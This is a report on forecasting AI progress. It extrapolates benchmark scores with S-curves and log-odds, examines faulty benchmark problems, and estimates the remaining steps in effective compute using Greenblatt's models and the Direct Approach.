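| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6% |

The first score comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a forecasting question that opened on the day of the tier's release. The next three are from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the corrected problems, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the final score.

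Suppose that someone in May 2026 wanted to predict the best score in September. In log-odds, 6.25% (the unrounded first score) is −2.71 and 48% is −0.08, a gain of 2.63 in ten months:

2.63 ÷ 10 = 0.263 a month

−0.08 + 4 × 0.263 = 0.97, or 73%

A straight line gives 65%, and an exponential gives an impossible 108%. Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, and its score of 97.6% was far above the straight-line prediction. Days later, it solved the last problem that had defeated every model, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

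The forecast also used the wrong ceiling, so its error doesn't necessarily mean that progress suddenly sped up. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 problems that Epoch corrected and seven that it removed. That is 19 of the original 50, so a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 62% on the old test.

If 62% was the highest achievable score on the old problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 61% of the maximum. It scored 59% on the corrected problems, so 62% seems about right, even though some models may have been given credit on a faulty problem.

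On an S-curve with ceiling L, ln(score ÷ (L − score)) rises at a constant rate. For L = 62%, it rose from −2.19 in July 2025 to 1.23 in May 2026, a gain of 3.42 in ten months. At that rate, it would reach 2.60 after four more months, when models should solve 93% of the sound problems. The observed result of 40 out of 41 fits this prediction, since its margin of error extends from 87% to almost 100%.

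Someone could have made nearly the same forecast in May. On 11 May, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these errors were real. A ceiling of two thirds gives a forecast of 90%. One success doesn't prove that the S-curve was the right shape, though, and the same method overestimated the score on Humanity's Last Exam.

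Forecasters did worse than this. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a small play-money market on the record at the end of 2026, whose rules allow for a corrected version of the test. In May, its traders put the chance of a score of 90% or more at only 4%. Their median was about 68%, below even the uncorrected S-curve. They may have treated the errors as a reason to expect lower scores, or doubted that the trend would continue. But forecasters have not always guessed too low on this benchmark. Traders in Manifold's earlier market, on the record at the end of 2025, thought 10–20% most likely, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell in that range.

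There is also a possible conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set. A model trained on those solutions should do better on these 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch keeps to itself. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, scoring 25% on the 28 and 55% on the 20. This suggests that leaked answers didn't help GPT-5.4 Pro, but it isn't evidence either way about Astra.

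### How fast other benchmarks are rising

Log-odds also let us compare speeds of improvement on different tests. The last column of this table shows how long it would take to get from 50% to 90% at each speed.

| Benchmark | Scores | Log-odds a month | Months from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% (mid-2026) to 62.7% (September 2026) | about 1.0 | 2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original problems | 6% (July 2025) to 48% (May 2026) | 0.26 | 8 |
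| Humanity's Last Exam, first ten months | 8% (January 2025) to 37% (November 2025) | 0.19 | 12 |
| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) to 46% (October 2026) | 0.15 | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, following year | 37% to 74%, with tools (November 2026) | 0.13 | 17 |

The tests also use different human references. On ARC-AGI-3, 100% is the efficiency of a typical member of the public who managed to finish a level. For OpenAI's research tasks, the reference is the time a person would need, and for Humanity's Last Exam, it is the specialist who wrote each question. A specialist in one field would fail in most others, so 74% on the whole exam is already far beyond any individual, although it may still be below what the question-writers would score together.

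Scores on the exam have risen at about half the speed of those on Tier 4. Astra had a near-perfect result on Tier 4 but came last on the exam in OpenAI's own comparison tables, as noze points out. One likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and reward on mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers, while the exam also requires recalling obscure facts. Another could be that wrong official answers lower the highest achievable score on the exam. If a tenth of them were wrong, 74% would be 82% of the achievable score, and the slowdown in the exam's second year would be smaller, from 0.20 to 0.16 a month instead of from 0.19 to 0.13.

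The research tasks resemble paid work more closely than the other tests do, and AI still fails more than half of them. If agents kept improving at the same rate, they would succeed at 80% of these tasks in about August 2027. That estimate is based on only two measurements, both by the company that makes the agents.

Results on some newer tests can't be extrapolated yet. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, and computer science students scored 72.4% on the original OSWorld, but the two versions have different tasks, so these scores don't measure the gap between AI and humans. A single score on the new version also doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

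### An S-curve for METR's time horizons

Forecasters can find a benchmark's ceiling by checking its answers, but METR's time horizon has no obvious ceiling, so fitting an S-curve to it requires estimating one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits such a curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and puts the turning point at 6 June 2025. If that date is right, the fastest growth was already over when the paper appeared in February 2026. METR had also tried an S-curve but put the turning point far in the future.

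An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so the implied ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. OpenAI's o3 came out seven weeks earlier and had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If the curve was at about two hours in early June, its ceiling is about four hours.

The simple S-curve was wrong, because models soon passed its ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, had one of about 12 hours, three times the ceiling. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but that changed most models' horizons by far less than a factor of three.

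METR's original exponential forecast was also too low. Doubling every seven months from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes gives just under five hours by February 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached more than double that.

The S-curve had fitted the earlier data well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured those errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting four minutes for a two-minute model adds only 4. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same at any length. Ge and colleagues also gave the S-curve an extra parameter and tested it on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge these problems and say the comparison isn't fair.

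The paper also models the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model, which learns from large amounts of text, and one for the later training that teaches it to reason. The base curve reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Up to July 2026, this model predicts about the same horizons as METR's exponential, so Opus 4.6's horizon was longer than it predicted too. After that, it predicts a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives.

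Ge and colleagues wanted to show that existing forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential improvement plausible. Their curve failed, but their best point still holds. Several technologies that each level off can together look like one smooth exponential, so a long straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't guarantee that the next technology will arrive in time to continue the trend.

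The paper's mathematical proof supports a weaker claim than this. It covers a product of several S-curves that have all been growing from the start. The growth rate of the product is the sum of its parts' growth rates, and each of those falls as the part nears its ceiling, so the total rate can only decline. METR's horizons grew faster after 2024, which this model can explain only if a new component appears partway through, as reasoning does in the fitted model. The size of the remaining gap then depends on how often such components appear, and two are too few to estimate a rate.

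### A slowdown or a faulty test

Scores can also level off because the questions still unsolved are flawed. FrontierMath seemed to reach such a limit in late 2025. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once grew more and more slowly, and seemed likely to level off below 50%. Counting problems solved by any model in any run raised the share to 57%, and the researcher guessed that it would stay below 70% no matter how many times the models were run.

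The apparent limit on what models could do came at least partly from errors in the benchmark. The 2026 review found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. On the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old problems and 82% on the corrected ones, with no change to the model. The 58% of problems without known errors almost exactly matches the share that at least one model had solved, though the match may be partly luck, since models can still find the answers to some flawed problems.

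In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who hasn't seen the official solutions might not score far above 84%. A model that scores well above that level could have seen the official solutions in training and reproduced details that the faulty tests require. OpenAI found evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems.

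The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so its 59.4% figure can't be applied to the other 362. But the often-failed problems are the right ones to check first when explaining a plateau. If the best models all fail the same questions and most of those questions are faulty, the plateau is weak evidence about the models' ability.

Faulty tests can also exaggerate ability. According to noze, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software through security flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Known flaws may appear in a model's training data, along with instructions for using them. A forecaster who saw only the first result would conclude that the gap on this skill had closed.

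*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studies saturation across 60 text benchmarks and distinguishes it from stagnation. In stagnation, the top scores are too close to tell apart but are not near the ceiling, so a new kind of model may spread them out again. The two are hard to separate in practice because the paper uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling.

Their index compares the spread of the top five scores with the margin of error:

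R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five score the same and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and older ones were somewhat more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

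The figure of 29 depends heavily on the researchers' decision to use the square root of the number of questions in the margin of error, instead of the number itself. They did this to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. For example, on a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, their formula treats the test as having 20 questions and gives an index of 0.84, or high saturation. With all 400 questions, the index is 0.03, which is low. When the researchers used the full number of questions for every benchmark, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks saturate sooner, but not about how many have saturated.

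An AI that saturates a test may have matched the best people, or they may still be far ahead on questions the test doesn't contain.

### Tasks on which AI still scores near zero

Curve-fitting has the opposite problem at the bottom of the scale. A model that fails all 48 problems on a test might have a true success rate of zero or 6%, since a model with a 6% rate would fail them all about one time in twenty. At Tier 4's pace of improvement, 0.26 log-odds a month, a model with a true rate of 0.1% is about 16 months behind one at 6%, yet both could score zero on the test.

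The first scores above zero are not much better for extrapolation. A straight line through the first two Tier 4 records, 6% and 13%, would have reached Astra's score in about spring 2029, two and a half years after Astra did.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) argues that trends are often reliable for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level, but are of little use for tasks that it can't do yet. People who predict future AI from current systems tend to imagine the same systems with fewer faults. He gives the example of a 2013 study in which Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well at tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody has written down rules. A table of what AI could do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, doesn't mention programming,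 mathematics, reading comprehension or making images, which had become some of the most prominent uses of AI by 2025.

Erdil makes the same objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started with the work that language models could affect, about 20% of the total measured by wages, and took 23% of that as worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of all work. The estimate may be reasonable for better versions of 2024's language models, but it leaves out work that those models couldn't do at all.

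Results on ARC-AGI-3 support Erdil's view. The best models scored near zero when the test came out in March 2026, and a trend line fitted then would have been useless. Six months later, Astra passed 60% on the stricter harness. ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote out each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. A new method like this can raise a score from near zero to more than half within one or two releases.

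For tasks on which AI scores near zero, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that the task is possible and gives a rough idea of the resources needed. He estimates that developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match a brain, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, and AI developers had used perhaps 10^30 in total by early 2025. If the algorithm is equally likely to be found in any of the 15 orders of magnitude between these figures, and developers cover three of them by 2030, the chance of finding it by then is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

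This is a useful answer to anyone who treats a score of zero as proof that a task is decades away. It is much less useful for predicting when AI will master a particular task, because a range of 15 orders of magnitude allows almost any date. The examples are also selective, because we remember the benchmarks that went from zero to saturation in a year and pay less attention to expected abilities that didn't arrive.

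Some new benchmarks are designed so that scores start near zero, and they have no human baseline. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems from the list left by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. A model that solves even one has done something the best mathematicians had not managed by then. A curve through the scores could show how fast AI is improving at such problems, but without a human baseline it can't show when AI will reach human level.

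## Counting the steps in computing power

A forecaster can count the remaining steps in orders of magnitude of effective compute by estimating how much human-scale ability each one buys:

OOMs remaining = gap in standard deviations ÷ standard deviations gained per OOM

years remaining = OOMs remaining ÷ OOMs gained per year

This method works without testing the best people in a field, but the forecaster still has to say where today's AI would rank in that field. That ranking is usually a guess, especially when a system's abilities are very uneven.

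### What one order of magnitude buys

Ryan Greenblatt makes this kind of estimate in the Redwood Research post that uses a field of 2 million people. His best guess is that a tenfold increase (one OOM) in effective compute, gained through better software, raises an AI's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession and also lets the developer run three times as many copies, each working 1.25 times as fast. The developer could instead choose fewer copies and more ability, or the reverse.

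Only the 1.2 SDs count towards the gap to the best person. The copies and the speed multiply the amount of work by 3.75 per OOM, but they don't improve its quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar point about the standard economic model of research. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible.

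### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt's main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that many people take. He converted each model's percentile into SDs and took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP Calculus, an average of 1.2. He estimates that the models differ by 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute, so the average gain was 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

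The individual results behind that average range from 0.3 SDs per OOM (the SAT, using the larger compute gap) to 1.9 (AP Calculus, using the smaller one). GPT-4 was also close to the maximum score on the verbal GRE, so that test may understate its gain. The SDs are mostly among students, not professionals. The exams also aren't evidence for the rest of the bundle, because GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-3.5, so the same money bought fewer copies.

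The next comparison uses OpenAI's early reasoning models on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and AIME, an American school mathematics contest. On these, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar. This again gives about 1 SD per OOM of compute.

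However, those tenfold increases were in reinforcement learning, which was only part of the training. If it made up a tenth of a model's total training compute, ten times as much of it would raise the total only 1.9-fold, or 0.28 OOMs, and a gain of 1 SD would mean 3.6 SDs per OOM of total compute. That share is hypothetical, but 1 SD per OOM is too low for total compute unless reinforcement learning already dominated it.

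AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, suggests faster gains. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best player to slightly above the best. Greenblatt estimates that gap at 1.9 SDs. Compute grew 2.7-fold, or 0.43 OOMs, over the same period, which gives a little over 4 SDs per OOM. But a program's strength partway through a run can be a poor guide to what a separate run planned well for that length would achieve. The final version used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. Greenblatt therefore settles on 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, and says the figure might be nearer 1 if the program couldn't search through possible moves while playing.

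The highest estimate comes from human brain size. People whose brains are 1 SD larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. One SD of brain size is about 12% of volume, so a tenfold increase would be about 20 SDs of size (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.12), or 6 SDs of IQ (20 × 0.3). Developers would also train a larger AI model on more data, so a tenfold increase in model size takes two OOMs of training compute. If a larger brain is like a larger model, the estimate is therefore 3 SDs per OOM.

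This calculation extrapolates from a weak correlation among people of similar brain size to brains ten times as large. Ageing and harmful genes may also shrink the brain and lower IQ, so size may cause less of the difference in IQ than the correlation suggests. But a larger brain doesn't get more data to learn from, so the comparison could understate the gain. Greenblatt gives the calculation little weight, though it raises his best guess somewhat.

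| Evidence | SDs per OOM | OOMs from rank 1,000 to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 on contests | about 1 | 1.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Greenblatt's best guess | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Language models are the closest match to the systems whose progress we want to predict, so a figure near 1 SD is reasonable. Greenblatt's own estimate is a bit above 1 SD, "with huge error bars". None of the four comparisons measures anyone doing a professional's whole job.

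### Rank instead of standard deviations

Greenblatt's alternative is that each OOM improves an AI's rank in a profession 20-fold, with the same extra copies and speed. He thinks this holds roughly everywhere above the top quarter of the field:

OOMs needed = log(current rank ÷ target rank) ÷ log 20

Moving from rank 1,000 to rank 1 in a field of 2 million takes log 1,000 ÷ log 20 = 2.3 OOMs if each OOM improves rank 20-fold. On the SD model, the same move is 1.6 SDs, which takes 1.6 ÷ 1.2 = 1.3 OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt assumes that effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, so the move would take 1.9 years on the first model and 1.1 years on the SD model.

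The models differ because the SD model makes each tenfold improvement in rank cheaper than the last:

| Improvement in rank | OOMs on the SD model | OOMs on the rank model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 to 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 to 100 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 100 to 10 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Whole distance | 2.7 | 3.8 |

An AI at the edge of the top 5% would therefore be 2.3 or 3.2 years from the best person, depending on the model. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from the last thousand or so places. Greenblatt prefers the rank model there because, from what he knows of earlier cases, AI moved through the top of the human range more slowly than the SD model implies.

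Ranks above the best person refer to imaginary populations. An AI one tenfold step above the best person matches the best of ten Earths. He finds the rank model too slow in this range. In the SD model, the best person on one Earth is 4.9 SDs above the median, the best of 500 Earths is at 6 SDs, and the best of 400,000 Earths is at 7 SDs. Going from 6 to 7 SDs takes 0.83 OOMs of compute and improves the rank nearly 800-fold, while the rank model gives only a 12-fold improvement for the same compute.

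Greenblatt uses Go as an example. He guesses that the best Go program that developers could train with 10^25 FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where programs overtook the best player, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. At 3 OOMs, the rank model reaches only the best of 8,000 Earths, while the SD model, for a field of 2 million, passes the best of a billion. But the rank model also reaches the best of a billion Earths at 6.9 OOMs, which is within Greenblatt's range, so the example is evidence against the rank model only if the true lead is less than 6.9 OOMs. Nobody can measure how well the best player from a billion Earths would play, either.

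For the distance to the best living person, the two models make a useful range, with the rank model giving the more cautious figure.

### How fast training compute is growing

Greenblatt's 1.2 OOMs a year is a 15-fold increase, which follows if training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. The fivefold figure is well supported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold (0.7 OOMs) a year since 2020. A separate summary by Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Spending and hardware trends are consistent with this, since training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year, which together imply 5.2-fold growth in compute.

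Recent growth may be slower. The largest run in Epoch's summary is Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An informal estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts one of 2026's largest models, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If both figures are right, the largest run grew only 2.6-fold in about a year. Developers have also stopped scaling up with every generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model was about two orders of magnitude larger than the last until GPT-5.

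Two limits could slow growth further. Leading developers have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI expects further lengthening to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, which runs should reach in about 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips to compensate. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is also growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs can't keep growing fivefold for long without taking an ever larger share of the world's chips. At 2.5-fold growth and threefold algorithmic progress, effective compute would gain 0.9 OOMs a year. Going from rank 1,000 to rank 1 would then take 1.5 years on the SD model and 2.6 on the rank model.

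### How fast algorithms are improving

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use threefold a year in *From AGI to ASI*. They combine this with hardware and investment to get about tenfold growth in effective compute, which they call conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

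Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the statistical estimates. Two of them, by Ho, Besiroglu et al. (2024) and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), are threefold a year. The post's own best guess is tenfold, because it is meant to include post-training, in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which found 16-fold to 60-fold and predicted about 20-fold for the following year.

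The last column adds the 0.7 OOMs from growth in training compute.

| Source | Algorithmic gain a year | Range given | Effective compute, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu et al. | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.2 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 1.2 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | none | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI's post | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.7 |
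| MIRI's expectation | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 2.0 |

The sixfold estimate shows why the ranges are so wide. Ho and colleagues compared models within three of Meta's LLaMA families. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so the comparison shows how much extra compute improves ability when the algorithms stay the same. They then attributed any further improvement in leading models to better algorithms. Their estimate of the yearly algorithmic gain was fourfold using the LLaMA 2 family and 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1, and they couldn't explain the difference.

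MIRI's figure instead measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which saves a lot of compute but doesn't produce a model better than any before it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period it studied, but that more training compute drove most of the progress at the frontier. Progress at the frontier will close the gap to the best people, so a forecaster should give the catch-up figures little weight.

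The disagreement also matters for whether AI research could accelerate itself with a fixed stock of chips and researchers. In Tadepalli's simulations of that question, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

### Faster algorithms don't always mean an earlier date

Replacing Greenblatt's 1.2 OOMs a year with 1.7 or 2.0 doesn't necessarily mean that AI will match the best people sooner. We have already observed how fast AI improved, so if effective compute grew faster than we thought over the same period, each OOM must have improved AI's abilities less.

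The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the top performer, as estimated earlier in this report, is about half a GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump, or 0.53 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues. With the LLaMA 2 figures, each OOM adds 0.46 units and effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, so 1.1 OOMs remain. With the LLaMA 3.1 figures, each OOM adds 0.28 units and effective compute grows by 2.0 OOMs a year, so 1.9 OOMs remain. Closing the gap takes just under a year in both cases, because both sets of figures reproduce the observed trend of 0.55 units a year.

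Greenblatt's two figures, growth of 1.2 OOMs a year and 1.2 SDs per OOM, come from separate evidence, so they need not have been equal. Together they imply 1.4 SDs a year. Raising the growth rate to 1.7 OOMs a year while keeping 1.2 SDs per OOM implies 2.0 SDs a year, and anyone who does this should check that AI has been moving through professions that fast.

Counting in OOMs is most useful when the inputs stop following their trend. If training compute stayed fixed, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year, according to the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. The remaining half jump would then take about 21 months instead of 11.

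Even 21 months could be too short, because some algorithms help only when there is a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various improvements. Most of the changes since 2017 gave the same modest saving at every size, less than tenfold in total. But switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved more compute at larger scales, 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, according to the Epoch post.

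Extending these curves to the scale of 2023's models gives a total compute saving of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. Measured logarithmically, 88% of it comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. So part of the apparently steady flow of new algorithms may be developers using more compute with a few old ones, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing once they get too far ahead of the available compute.

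The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. It also doesn't explain why models improved during a year when, according to the Epoch post, training compute hardly grew. Better training data is a more likely cause of that improvement.

### Estimates from the brain

Before there was good data on language models, forecasters used biology to estimate compute requirements. The roboticist Hans Moravec asked in 1998 when computer hardware would match the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra combined six biological anchors, and her distribution for the training compute needed covered more than 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At 1.2 OOMs a year, 20 OOMs would take nearly 17 years.

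Her median date was about 2050. The Epoch post reports criticism that this may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated software progress, and it puts her more recent estimate in the 2030s. The method is also hard to check before human-level AI arrives, because it predicts the arrival date but not what weaker systems should be able to do.

### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed the Direct Approach as a more testable way to estimate the compute required. They argue that if an expert judge can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the human. Competence doesn't require imitation, since a Go program can play superbly without playing like a person. The compute needed for perfect imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

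The calculation starts with prediction loss, which falls towards a floor as developers add compute. The floor, E, is the part of human text that no model could predict. The excess above it measures how much the model's text differs from human text:

excess loss = loss − E

This excess is also the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge gets about who wrote the text. The judge starts at even odds and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, which is 2.2 in log-odds. A judge who is right nine times out of ten has gathered 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 nats on average. People notice less than an ideal judge, so they need more text, by a slowdown factor s:

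tokens needed = 1.76 × s ÷ excess loss

For example, if the excess is 0.1 nats, an ideal judge needs about 18 tokens, and a person with a slowdown of 50 needs about 880.

The last step is to convert the required excess loss into compute. Barnett and Besiroglu used the scaling law that Hoffmann et al. (2022) fitted to language models. Under this law, excess loss is proportional to compute^(−0.15) when compute is split optimally between model size and data. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the length of text a judge needs by only 1.4, and making that length ten times greater takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

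Epoch AI built a forecast on this method. The target was the ability to write convincing scientific papers, and an internal poll put the required length between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (an 80% interval). The median slowdown was 53. Combining that slowdown with the middle of the length range, about 21,000 tokens, gives:

excess loss = 1.76 × 53 ÷ 21,000 = 0.0044 nats

According to the scaling law, that takes about 10^35 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The estimate ranges from about 10^28 FLOP for the shortest length in the interval to more than 10^41 for the longest. The range for the slowdown, from about 10 to 290, moves the answer by another 9 or 10 orders of magnitude. The full distribution was so wide that it gave some probability to amounts of compute developers had already used.

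Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI moved its estimates towards 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. It kept five sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, so 10^35 became about 10^32. With projections for spending, chips and algorithms, the model gave a 57% chance by 2030 of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and a median date of 2029.

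### How later models compare with the bound

The informal figure for 2026's largest run is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. With three years of algorithmic progress since 2023, that is equivalent to between 10^28.5 FLOP (at threefold a year) and 10^30 FLOP (at tenfold) using 2023 algorithms. The full bound of 10^35 is then 5 to 6.5 OOMs away, or about three to five and a half years from mid-2026, depending on the rate. The adjusted figure of 10^32 is about one to three years away, close to the original median of 2029. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the wait here because the target is a fixed amount of compute.

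The same formula implies that a person would need to read roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, or a few pages, to tell the largest current models from human experts. This is hard to check with a chatbot, because developers train chatbots further after the stage that the scaling law describes. That training gives them a recognisable style and teaches them to solve problems in ways that people don't. A judge might spot the style within a paragraph without learning anything about the model's ability.

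Current models can already finish software tasks that take people hours and solve research-grade mathematics problems. In some fields, then, models have become competent before learning to imitate people, as the Go example shows is possible. These results are consistent with the bound, but they suggest it is many OOMs too high to be a good central estimate in fields where a program can check the answers.

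The bound is less secure for the best human performance. The best few people in a field write hardly any of the text that models learn from, so a model could imitate the average scientific paper almost perfectly and still be unable to write the best ones. A judge who reads only the finished paper may also miss a false result that a laboratory test would reveal. A forecaster should therefore treat 10^35 as a bound only for matching typical experts, and only if the judges are good enough to notice the errors that matter.

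Barnett and Besiroglu suggested experiments to narrow the range. To measure the slowdown, volunteers would read text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. Researchers could also apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare its predictions with the compute that programs needed to match people. Cutting the uncertainty about the slowdown from a factor of 30 to a factor of 3 would remove about 6.5 OOMs from the range, or more than five years of progress at Greenblatt's rate.

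## Counting the steps to doing a whole job

A high test score doesn't show that an AI system could do a whole job, so a forecaster counting the steps to that point first has to say what the job requires. Forecasters have done this most thoroughly for software engineering at an AI company, because AI that could do all of that work would probably speed up the development of better AI.

Many of their estimates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which has used two targets:

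- A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. It is cheap enough that 5% of the company's computing budget would run 30 copies for every human research engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic used this target in April 2025.
- An automated coder is AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group has used this target in 2026.

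It would be hard to tell when AI had become an automated coder. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that no company will ever face such a choice, so no event can settle a disagreement about whether AI has got there. The group accepted the criticism but said every alternative it had considered seemed worse. Another reader suggested waiting until a company's spending on AI approaches its payroll, which outsiders could at least try to measure.

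### Doublings of task length

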